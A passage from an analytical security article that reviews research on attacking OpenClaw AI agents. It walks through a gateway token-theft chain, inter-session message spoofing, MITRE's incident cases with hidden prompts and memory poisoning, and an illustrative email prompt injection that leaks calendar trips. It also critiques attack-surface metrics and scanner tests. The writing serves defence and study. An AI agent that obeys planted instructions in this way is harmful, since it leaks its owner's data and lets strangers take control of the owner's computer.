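2. Context manipulation: that content changes what the model believes or what it thinks the owner wants.
3. Execution: the agent makes tool calls it would not otherwise make.
4. Credential access: the attacker obtains a token or password that opens more than the agent could already reach.
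5. Privilege escalation: the attacker gains more power, often by rewriting the rules on what the agent may run.
6. Impact: the attacker steals data, runs programs on the owner's computer or spreads to other users.

Five of the stages come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers break into conventional computer systems. Suwansathit and colleagues added another stage, context manipulation, and marked the stages at which an attacker could exploit each of their ten attack surfaces.

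| Surface | Initial access | Context manipulation | Execution | Credential access | Privilege escalation | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel input | • | • | | | | |
| Plug-ins and skills | • | • | | | | • |
| Context window | | • | • | | | |
| Gateway | | | • | • | • | |
| Tool dispatch | | | • | | • | • |
| Exec policy | | | | | • | • |
| Container | | | | | • | • |
| Host OS | | | | | | • |
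| Model provider | | • | • | | | |
| Inter-agent messages | • | • | • | • | • | • |

Apart from inter-agent messages, each surface covers at most three of the six stages, so an attacker who needs all six has to cross several parts of the system. The row for inter-agent messages is mostly a forecast, since only one of the 470 advisories concerns that surface.

The matrix also omits some known attacks. The gateway has no mark under initial access, although the ClawJacked web page connected directly to it. Skills have no mark under credential access, although malicious skills are often designed to steal credentials. A defender can use the marks as suggestions for what to check, but an empty cell does not mean there is no risk.

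### Is context manipulation new?

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that context manipulation has no equivalent in ATT&CK, because the attacker changes what the model believes without running any code or breaking any rule. This seems right about ATT&CK's list of stages, but MITRE's other catalogue, ATLAS, already covered the techniques. In its February investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE filed prompt injection under execution, and the poisoning of an agent's memory or conversation under persistence (keeping a foothold). The paper's new idea is to make these techniques a separate stage.

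Invoice fraud is also an older counterpart to this idea. An employee tricked into paying a false invoice uses real authority, so the bank sees a valid payment. Deceiving a model is similar, except that the model may read strangers' messages all day unsupervised.

A separate stage is still useful because it highlights the period after hostile text arrives and before the first bad tool call, when software can label the text or take tools away.

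### The gateway token chain

Their main example combines three flaws in OpenClaw, all since fixed. The attack would go like this:

1. Text from a stranger gets the model to make a tool call that names the attacker's server as the gateway to contact.
2. OpenClaw's client connects to that server and sends its stored gateway token.
3. The attacker uses the token to connect to the owner's real gateway as an operator.
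4. The attacker adds a program to the list of approved commands, and the agent can then run it with full access to the computer.

Each flaw came from an assumption that made sense to someone working on one part of the code.

| Assumption | Why it looked reasonable | Why it failed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool call names only gateways that the owner uses | An owner may have a gateway at home and another on a server | The model writes the tool call, and strangers can influence the model | Accept only the local gateway or the remote one in the owner's settings |
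| Any gateway the client contacts may receive the stored token | A gateway normally requires credentials | The owner supplied the token, but the model could supply the address | Require separate credentials for any address given in the call |
| Anyone who may run commands may also change the approvals | An operator already has a lot of power over the machine | The approvals exist to limit that power | Refuse approval changes sent through the method for running commands |

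The third step requires the attacker to be able to connect to the gateway, a condition that Suwansathit and colleagues do not discuss. If the gateway listens only on localhost, a remote attacker with a token would also need the gateway to be exposed or a way in through the owner's network or browser. Suwansathit and colleagues worked out the chain from the code changes that fixed it and do not report running it from start to finish.

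#### Why the ratings missed it

Suwansathit and colleagues describe the flaws as individually moderate or high in severity, but the whole chain gives an outsider control of the computer. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026) scores the flaw that let a tool call choose the address at 7.6 out of 10 (high). But it describes the usual result as an attempted outgoing connection and does not mention a lost token.

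The order of the fixes may explain this. OpenClaw's change log lists the token fix beside the fix for Slack channel topics, which came after version 2026.2.2. The address flaw lasted until version 2026.2.14, so the client had probably stopped sending stored tokens to such addresses by the time anyone scored that flaw.

The advisory also assumes that, in a typical installation, only authenticated operators and trusted automation can trigger the tool call. This doesn't account for who writes the text that the model reads before using the tool, so a stranger's email could trigger the call indirectly.

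For the approval step, Suwansathit and colleagues cite an advisory about a related flaw, which let a client skip approval by setting a field in its own request to "approved". The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* (2026) rates that flaw critical, even though the attacker must already be able to authenticate. So not every related flaw scored below the whole chain. But a score covers one flaw under stated conditions, and someone reading only that advisory would not learn that another flaw could supply the authentication token.

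OpenClaw's dashboard had a similar flaw. It took a gateway address from a web link, connected at once and sent the stored token. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) traces the attack beyond the token leak to code running on the owner's machine, and rates its severity 8.8. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw by asking the user to confirm a new address.

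#### Where to break the chain

Fixing any one of the three flaws would have broken this chain, but the best place to break it is the point where the client sends the token. Mier's code change *Security* made the client refuse to contact a gateway at an address given in the call unless the caller also supplies credentials for it. An attacker might still choose the address but would no longer receive the owner's token.

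Restricting the addresses also works, but programmers have to do it everywhere an address can enter, which meant at least three places, including the dashboard. OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): block node.invoke exec approvals* removes a dangerous power by blocking changes to the approvals. But a thief would still have a working token, and until version 2026.2.14 could have used the neighbouring flaw instead.

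Even a well-placed fix protects only the code that uses it. After reviewers found the rule in Mier's change too strict, an intermediate version exempted local addresses, but the final code has no exemption. In July, GitLab's advisory database described another feature that could send gateway credentials to a local address chosen by the model. This was essentially the same mistake, though less dangerous because an attacker would need a program listening on the same computer. Version 2026.5.2 fixed it.

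The mistake about who may change the rules also recurred in OpenClaw. A guard meant to stop the model from changing protected gateway settings relied on a list that programmers maintained by hand, and the list fell behind as OpenClaw added settings. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) scores this flaw 8.8. The repaired guard rejects changes by default.

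Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a single checkpoint for requests that pass between parts of the system. Each request would carry a record of who started it (the owner, an agent or another session), and the checkpoint would check whether that party may run this command with these arguments. Developers would then be less likely to forget a check when adding a feature, but a wrong record could cause errors in every decision that depends on it.

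### Messages between sessions

When one agent session sent a message to another, OpenClaw kept no record of where the message came from. Model providers generally expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored the message as a user's turn. Nothing in the stored conversation distinguished it from something the owner had typed.

Suppose the imagined assistant's owner sets up one session to read email and another to run shell commands. If a stranger's email takes over the first session, that session can message the second, which receives the stranger's instruction as if it came from the owner. The attacker needs no further flaw to get from one session to the other. The memory system also treated these messages as the owner's words, so the instruction could return later.

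OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.13, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026). The message is still a user's turn, which keeps it compatible with every provider, but it now carries a provenance label, a record of where it came from. There are three labels:

| Label | Origin |
|---|---|
| `external_user` | A person outside the system |
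| `inter_session` | Another agent session |
| `internal_system` | OpenClaw itself |

The software uses the label in two ways. When it rebuilds a conversation for the model, it puts a short notice before any message from another session. The model may ignore this notice, as it may ignore the warning around a web page. The memory code skips such messages regardless of what the model does. For owners who could not update immediately, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22455* (2026) lists restricting messages between sessions as a workaround and advises against treating the "user" role alone as proof of authority.

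Suwansathit and colleagues write that outsiders cannot forge the label because OpenClaw accepts only the three permitted values. That check would reject an invented label but not a permitted one attached to the wrong message, so the protection depends on who can set the label.

The label also identifies the last sender, not necessarily the original author. If the email session copies a stranger's sentence into its message, the label shows that an agent sent the message but not that a stranger wrote the sentence. Suwansathit and colleagues propose labelling every piece of text that enters the context window and using those labels to decide which tool calls to permit. This would work here only if the stranger's label stayed with the sentence when an agent copied or summarised it, which is much harder than labelling a message once.

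### MITRE's four cases

MITRE's investigation provides a second set of chains, from incidents that security researchers reported in January and February 2026.

| Date | Way in | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | A control panel open to the internet | The researcher read credentials from the configuration file and prompted the agent through its chat window | Administrator access inside the container |
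| 26 January | A skill with a hidden prompt | Flaws in the marketplace's interface helped it pass 4,000 downloads in an hour | The attacker's code could run on users' computers |
| 1 February | A link to a malicious page | The attack reached the local gateway, turned off user confirmation and left the sandbox | Commands on the owner's computer |
| 3 February | Hidden instructions in a web page | The agent ran a script that planted instructions in its future system prompts | Lasting remote control of the agent |

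The four cases are only partly independent of the Texas A&M analysis. The 1 February case is the dashboard flaw, and Suwansathit and colleagues cite its advisory in their account of the gateway chain. The cases show what was possible, but because all four come from researchers, they don't show how often criminals did it.

These cases are still a good test of the six stages. The web-link attack didn't need to deceive the model, because the attacker took over the gateway directly. In the control-panel case, the attacker could give the agent orders as its owner. So context manipulation, though common in attacks on agents, is not necessary. In the web-page case, the most important step was persistence, which has no stage of its own in the six-stage chain. Suwansathit and colleagues mention lasting backdoors under impact, but here the planted instructions were a way to give the agent new orders.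 An attack like this returns to context manipulation every time the agent starts.

MITRE graphed the cases to find the steps they share. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these steps chokepoints, meaning techniques that attackers rely on. The most common were prompt injection, tool calls and changes to the agent's configuration. Configuration changes look like the best of these to block, because an assistant needs to read outside text and use tools but rarely needs to change its own settings. However, four cases are too few to rank the techniques with any confidence.

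A shared step helps defenders only if the attacker has no way around it. *Claw Chain* (2026), from the data-security company Cyera, describes four more OpenClaw flaws, with severity scores from 7.7 to 9.6. An attacker who could already run code in the sandbox could steal secrets through either of two flaws, one in how OpenClaw read files and the other in how it checked commands. A third flaw let a program claim to belong to the owner, and the fourth let it write outside the sandbox and leave a backdoor. OpenClaw fixed all four in April.

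In an attack tree, the steps of the gateway chain are joined by AND, so fixing any one of them stops the attack. The two ways of stealing secrets in Claw Chain are joined by OR, so a defender has to close both to prevent the theft. A defender who has broken one chain should therefore look for other routes to the same result.

### Tracing a path through the imagined assistant

A list of threats for each component can include every step of an attack and still miss how the steps combine. OpenClaw's February threat model included token theft and tampering with the agent's configuration. However, it covered theft only from files on disk, and it rated tampering as a medium risk because it "requires local access". Neither assumption held in the gateway chain, because the token was stolen over the network and whoever held it could change the approvals remotely. The document also outlined three attack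 chains, but none used the gateway token or moved from one session to another.

One remedy is to write beside each threat what the attacker needs and what the attacker gains. Threat *b* can follow threat *a* if:

needs(*b*) ⊆ gains(*a*) + what the attacker already has

A list of 22 threats, like the one in OpenClaw's February document, has 462 ordered pairs (22 × 21), too many to consider one by one. It is quicker to start from a few outcomes the owner fears and work backwards. For example, the owner of the imagined assistant might not want a stranger to know when the house will be empty. The calendar holds that information, and it can leave in an invitation. Working back from there gives this path:

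| Step | Boundary crossed | Attacker needs | Attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email that looks like a hotel booking asks guests to copy future trips to a "travel desk" address | Mail server to context window | The owner's email address | Text that the model reads |
| The assistant saves the request as a note | Context window to memory | A model that follows the text | An instruction with no sign of who wrote it |
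| Weeks later, the owner asks for a trip to go in the calendar, and the assistant adds the address as a guest | Memory to a later run | A note that looks like the owner's preference | A calendar event with the attacker on it |
| The calendar service emails the invitation | Calendar to the outside world | Permission for the assistant to add guests | The dates and the hotel |

An email causes the assistant to use the owner's calendar token on the attacker's behalf, so the attacker never steals a credential or gains a privilege, and no component malfunctions. Someone reviewing only the calendar code would see an ordinary invitation, and the email that caused it might be gone by then.

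The owner could stop this attack at the note by having the software refuse to save anything from a stranger's email without approval. That would also stop other attacks that depend on memory, but not an email that gets the assistant to add a guest without saving a note first. Allowing the assistant to invite only people in the owner's contacts would stop both this attack and the one that skips the note, provided an email can't get the assistant to add a contact.

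## Measuring an attack surface

An owner who has closed some of these paths may want to know how much smaller the assistant's attack surface has become. Counting the remaining entry points is a poor way to find out, because one that anyone can reach is worse than one that requires a password. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, therefore gave each part of the surface a weight:

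contribution = damage potential / effort

Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do by using a part of the system, and effort is the work needed to gain access to that part. The parts' contributions are added separately for entry and exit points, channels, and untrusted data, giving three numbers. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) is the journal version of this work.

### Two entry points of the assistant

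An entry point's damage potential depends on the privilege its code runs with, and the effort needed to attack it depends on the access an attacker needs. In a comparison of two mail servers, Manadhata and colleagues gave administrator privilege a 5 and ordinary user privilege a 3. They gave a 3 to access that required a login and a 1 to access open to anyone.

Suppose the imagined assistant fetches email under its owner's ordinary account, but the owner installed the gateway with administrator rights. The same numbers give:

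| Entry point | Damage potential | Effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that fetches email | Owner's account: 3 | None, since anyone can send an email: 1 | 3.00 |
| Gateway method that changes settings | Administrator: 5 | A valid token: 3 | 1.67 |
| Total | | | 4.67 |

Running the gateway under the owner's ordinary account would reduce its contribution to 1 and the total to 4.

The weights are a matter of judgement. If the owner gave administrator rights a weight of 10, the gateway would contribute 3.33 and overtake the email code. Manadhata and colleagues found the same problem when they compared two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, with almost equal numbers of entry and exit points (107 and 109). ProFTPD scored lower than Wu-FTPD with one set of weights (349.7 against 444.6) and higher with another (1,785.3 against 1,672.1). They recommend medium-sized steps between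 privilege levels so that both privilege and access affect the result, which is a sensible convention but doesn't make the result more accurate.

The metric is more reliable for comparing one system before and after a change, because removing an entry point lowers the score whatever the weights are.

Effort is also hard to judge for agents. The shell tool is an entry point too, because it receives the model's output. Only the agent runtime can call it directly, which suggests an effort of 3. But a stranger's email can lead the model to call it, which suggests an effort of 1 and triples the tool's contribution to the attack surface. The lower effort is the safer assumption.

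Evidence that such scores predict attacks is limited. Of 20 system administrators whom Manadhata and colleagues surveyed, 70% agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use something, and 20% disagreed. They did not check their scores against real attacks, but they do give an encouraging example. The Sasser worm exploited an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and XP. It did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators.

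*Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) offers broader support for concentrating on exposed code. It used records of which functions were running to estimate the attack surface of Windows 8. The estimated surface included 48.4% of the program files, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities.

Later metrics still use hand-set weights. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tamimi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to power grids. It measured damage by physical effects, such as how much electricity demand an attack would leave unmet, but still used hand-set scores for protection, with a 3 for AES encryption and a 2 for the older 3DES. An agent's owner could similarly measure damage by, say, the number of customer records an attacker could reach.

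### What the advisory counts measure

Counting published advisories requires no weights. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, objects that such counts ignore how each system is configured. It adds that counting known bugs misses undiscovered ones and treats a trivial bug the same as a disastrous one.

Those objections apply to the 470 OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted. The advisories date from 31 January to 15 April 2026, and the table compares them with an earlier snapshot from February.

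| Attack surface | February | April | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) | +4.6 |
| Channel input | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) | +6.9 |
| Exec policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) | −7.8 |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) | −6.4 |
| Container | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) | −0.6 |
| Plug-ins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) | +2.3 |
| Context window | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) | −0.3 |
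| Host OS | 0 | 3 (0.6%) | +0.6 |
| Model provider | 0 | 2 (0.4%) | +0.4 |
| Inter-agent messages | 0 | 1 (0.2%) | +0.2 |
| Total | 190 | 470 | |

The command policy had the most advisories in February but fell to third by April. The gateway moved into first place and had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

Readers of the paper should check which count a passage uses, because its detailed sections still give the February figures, including 40 advisories for the gateway, 35 for channels and 7 for skills. One section discusses 57 advisories under tool dispatch, which combines the February figures for tool dispatch (40) and the container (17). Comparing these figures with the April totals could lead a reader to mistake a difference in dates for a difference in risk.

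Advisory counts depend heavily on how many people are looking for flaws. Researchers filed about four advisories a day against OpenClaw up to 16 February, more than twelve a day for the rest of that month, and about five a day from March to mid-April. The jump probably reflects a surge of interest after the first audit, since the code is unlikely to have become three times as flawed for twelve days. By 15 May the project had published 602 advisories, according to Zhang and colleagues.

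Advisory counts also depend on how the code is divided. The gateway and the channels have nearly equal totals, but the channel advisories are spread over 15 adapters, about eight each. An owner who uses only Telegram is exposed to one adapter and the whole gateway, so the gateway should concern that owner much more. Duplicated code also raises the count. The 13 advisories about changeable names might have been one if all the adapters had shared a single faulty function.

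The context window's count of 11 advisories is the easiest to misread, because a successful injection often leaves no defect to report. The counts also don't reflect how injection bypasses the other defences. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the command policy receives only a legitimate tool call, not the text that led to it.

Updates also affect the two kinds of risk differently. Installing the fix for a gateway flaw removes that flaw, but the assistant will keep reading text from strangers, which may contain planted instructions. To judge that risk, an owner needs to know how often the model follows such instructions and what its tools would let it do.

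### The Montréal score

Jamshidi and colleagues, at Polytechnique Montréal, tried to combine several of these considerations in one score for OpenClaw. For each exposure *i*, such as a gateway port or the route for installing skills, they multiply four factors, and then add up the results:

*A* = Σ *Pᵢ* × *Iᵢ* × *γᵢ* × *λᵢ*

| Factor | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| *P*, probability | Share of test attacks that succeed | Depends on which attacks the researchers try |
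| *I*, impact | Share of the system's resources and credentials that the attacker can then reach | A bank password may count no more than a weather service's key |
| *γ*, privilege gain | Privilege after the attack divided by privilege before it | Needs a numerical scale for privilege |
| *λ*, persistence | How long the exposure is likely to stay open | A flaw fixed within a day scores low, although a day is long enough to copy an inbox |

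Each factor has to lie between 0 and 1. Measuring probability with repeated attacks is an improvement on guessing it from access rights, but the other factors bring back the problem of chosen weights. Privilege, for example, comes from this formula:

privilege = *α* × (number of credentials) + *β* × log(number of possible actions + 1)

The researchers choose *α* and *β* according to how much they think credentials and actions matter. The logarithm makes each extra action count for less than the one before, whatever that action does. Giving the imagined assistant a fifth tool therefore adds the same amount of privilege whether the tool looks up the weather or deletes files.

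The limit of 1 causes a more basic problem for privilege gain. An attack that leaves privilege unchanged has a ratio of 1, and any attack that increases it has a ratio above 1. Cutting every ratio off at 1 would make a complete takeover look the same as no gain. Dividing every ratio by the largest avoids this, but then each score depends on the others. For example, ratios of 2 and 4 become scores of 0.5 and 1. If someone discovers a third attack with a ratio of 8, the first two scores drop to 0.25 and 0.5, although neither attack has become less dangerous. This makes it hard to compare versions of OpenClaw, which is one of the score's intended uses.

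Jamshidi and colleagues also measure how evenly the risk is spread, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is one exposure's share of the total score. Low entropy means a few exposures account for most of the risk, so a defender can concentrate on those. High entropy means the risk is spread out, so a defender needs several layers of defence. In their tests, entropy rose from 0.42 in normal use to 0.71 under prompt injection, and fell to 0.55 with defences in place.

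However, entropy can rise even when the total risk falls. Suppose email contributes 0.06 to the assistant's score and the gateway contributes 0.02. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.56. If the owner cuts the email risk to 0.02, the total score halves, but entropy rises to 0.69 because the two risks are now equal. The owner can use entropy to help decide where to work, but needs the total score to check whether the work succeeded. The study's tables give the entropy but no total score for OpenClaw.

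Some of the study's other conclusions rest on little data. It reports that stronger attackers gained more privilege, but the correlation was 0.235 across nine data points, which could easily be chance. On a separate risk score, the defences reduced the risk from attacks that confuse the model about its role by 0.15, but the risk rose by 0.01 for hidden instructions, which the owner of an email assistant has most reason to fear.

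### Seven agents and one attack

The study's best-known result concerns systems in which several agents consider the same request and each proposes an action. Attacks succeeded in 24% of 800 trials with one agent, and in 86% with seven agents when the software acted if any one of them proposed the harmful action.

Seven independent agents would give almost exactly that figure, since 1 − (1 − 0.24)⁷ ≈ 0.85. Agents are independent if an attack that fools one is no more likely than usual to fool the next. If the agents always failed together, the figure would stay at 0.24, the same as for a single agent. Real agents should fall somewhere in between, because they read the same text and often run on the same model. Jamshidi and colleagues used only three models, so some of the seven agents must have shared one.

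They then repeated the experiment with a rule that at least half of the agents had to propose the same action. The table compares both sets of results with what independent agents would give.

| Agents | Any one can act: measured | Any one can act: if independent | Majority needed: measured | Majority needed: if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
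| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The first rule's results almost perfectly fit the assumption that agents fail independently, but the majority rule's results do not fit it at all. Under that assumption, adding agents would make a majority vote safer, but in the experiment it made the vote more dangerous.

Correlated failures can't fully explain the difference. With three agents, at least one failed in 57% of trials and at least two failed in 33%. The average was therefore at least 0.57 + 0.33 = 0.90 failures per trial, or 0.30 per agent, which is more than the 0.24 reported for a single agent. The study's separate figures for the three models are also higher, at 0.31, 0.35 and 0.37. If the true rate per agent was about 0.34, at least one of seven independent agents would have failed in 95% of trials, not 86%. The close match with the formula is therefore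 weak evidence that the agents failed independently.

The general direction of the result is still believable, because a system that acts on any agent's proposal gives an attacker more chances. A majority vote was much safer, but even with three agents it did worse than a single agent, so adding agents to vote is not a reliable way to secure an assistant. The result also doesn't apply to every system with several agents. If one agent reads email and another manages the calendar, they are not voting on the same action, and the risk depends on what each can do and what they tell each other.

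### Testing a scanner on later flaws

ClawAudit instead looks for flaws in the agent's source code. Zhang and colleagues based its rules on past advisories and wrote them for two existing code scanners. Semgrep looks for patterns in the structure of code, and CodeQL queries a database built from the code.

The researchers started with the 602 advisories and removed those with no identifiable fix or no code that the scanners could read, which left 446. They used the 229 published before 1 April to write the rules, and collected the 217 later ones only after the rules were finished. They then measured recall, the share of the known flaws that each scanner detected.

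| Scanner | Recall with its standard rules | Recall with ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% (47 of 217) | 66.8% (145 of 217) |
| CodeQL | 13.8% (30 of 217) | 75.1% (163 of 217) |

Recall on the later advisories was within four percentage points of recall on the earlier ones, so ClawAudit's rules were not just fitted to old flaws. Semgrep's standard rules did badly partly because they were designed for ordinary web applications. For example, 15 flaws across all 446 advisories involved a program following a link to a file it should not touch. Semgrep found none of them with its standard rules and 13 with ClawAudit's.

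These figures probably overstate how well the scanners located the flaws. A scanner got credit if it flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed, even an unrelated line, so a rule that flagged every file would have scored 100%. ClawAudit was more selective, producing roughly one warning for every five files in OpenClaw's full code. But files that need security fixes may contain more risky-looking code than most, which would make lucky hits more common. The test also covers only flaws that had already been found and published, so a recall of 75.1% does not mean that the scanner finds three-quarters of all the flaws in OpenClaw.

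False alarms were a bigger problem in practice. Zhang and colleagues ran both scanners on OpenClaw's code as it stood on 5 June. Semgrep gave 3,473 warnings and CodeQL gave 3,756. They checked 25 from each, and only three in each sample were correct, a precision of 12%. They counted a warning as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule described, even if an attacker could not exploit it. Precision across all the warnings may be even lower, because the researchers spread their sample over many rules, and the sampled warnings from the rules that produced the most warnings were all incorrect.

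The scanners also missed many flaws that depend on what the programmer intended. For example, code with an incomplete list of blocked commands looks the same as code with a complete one. Even with ClawAudit's rules, Semgrep found 37.5% of such flaws and CodeQL found 50%.

All six correct warnings came from narrow rules, such as one that checks whether a sandbox is off by default. A developer could run those rules on every code change and save the broad rules, which produce thousands of warnings, for occasional audits.
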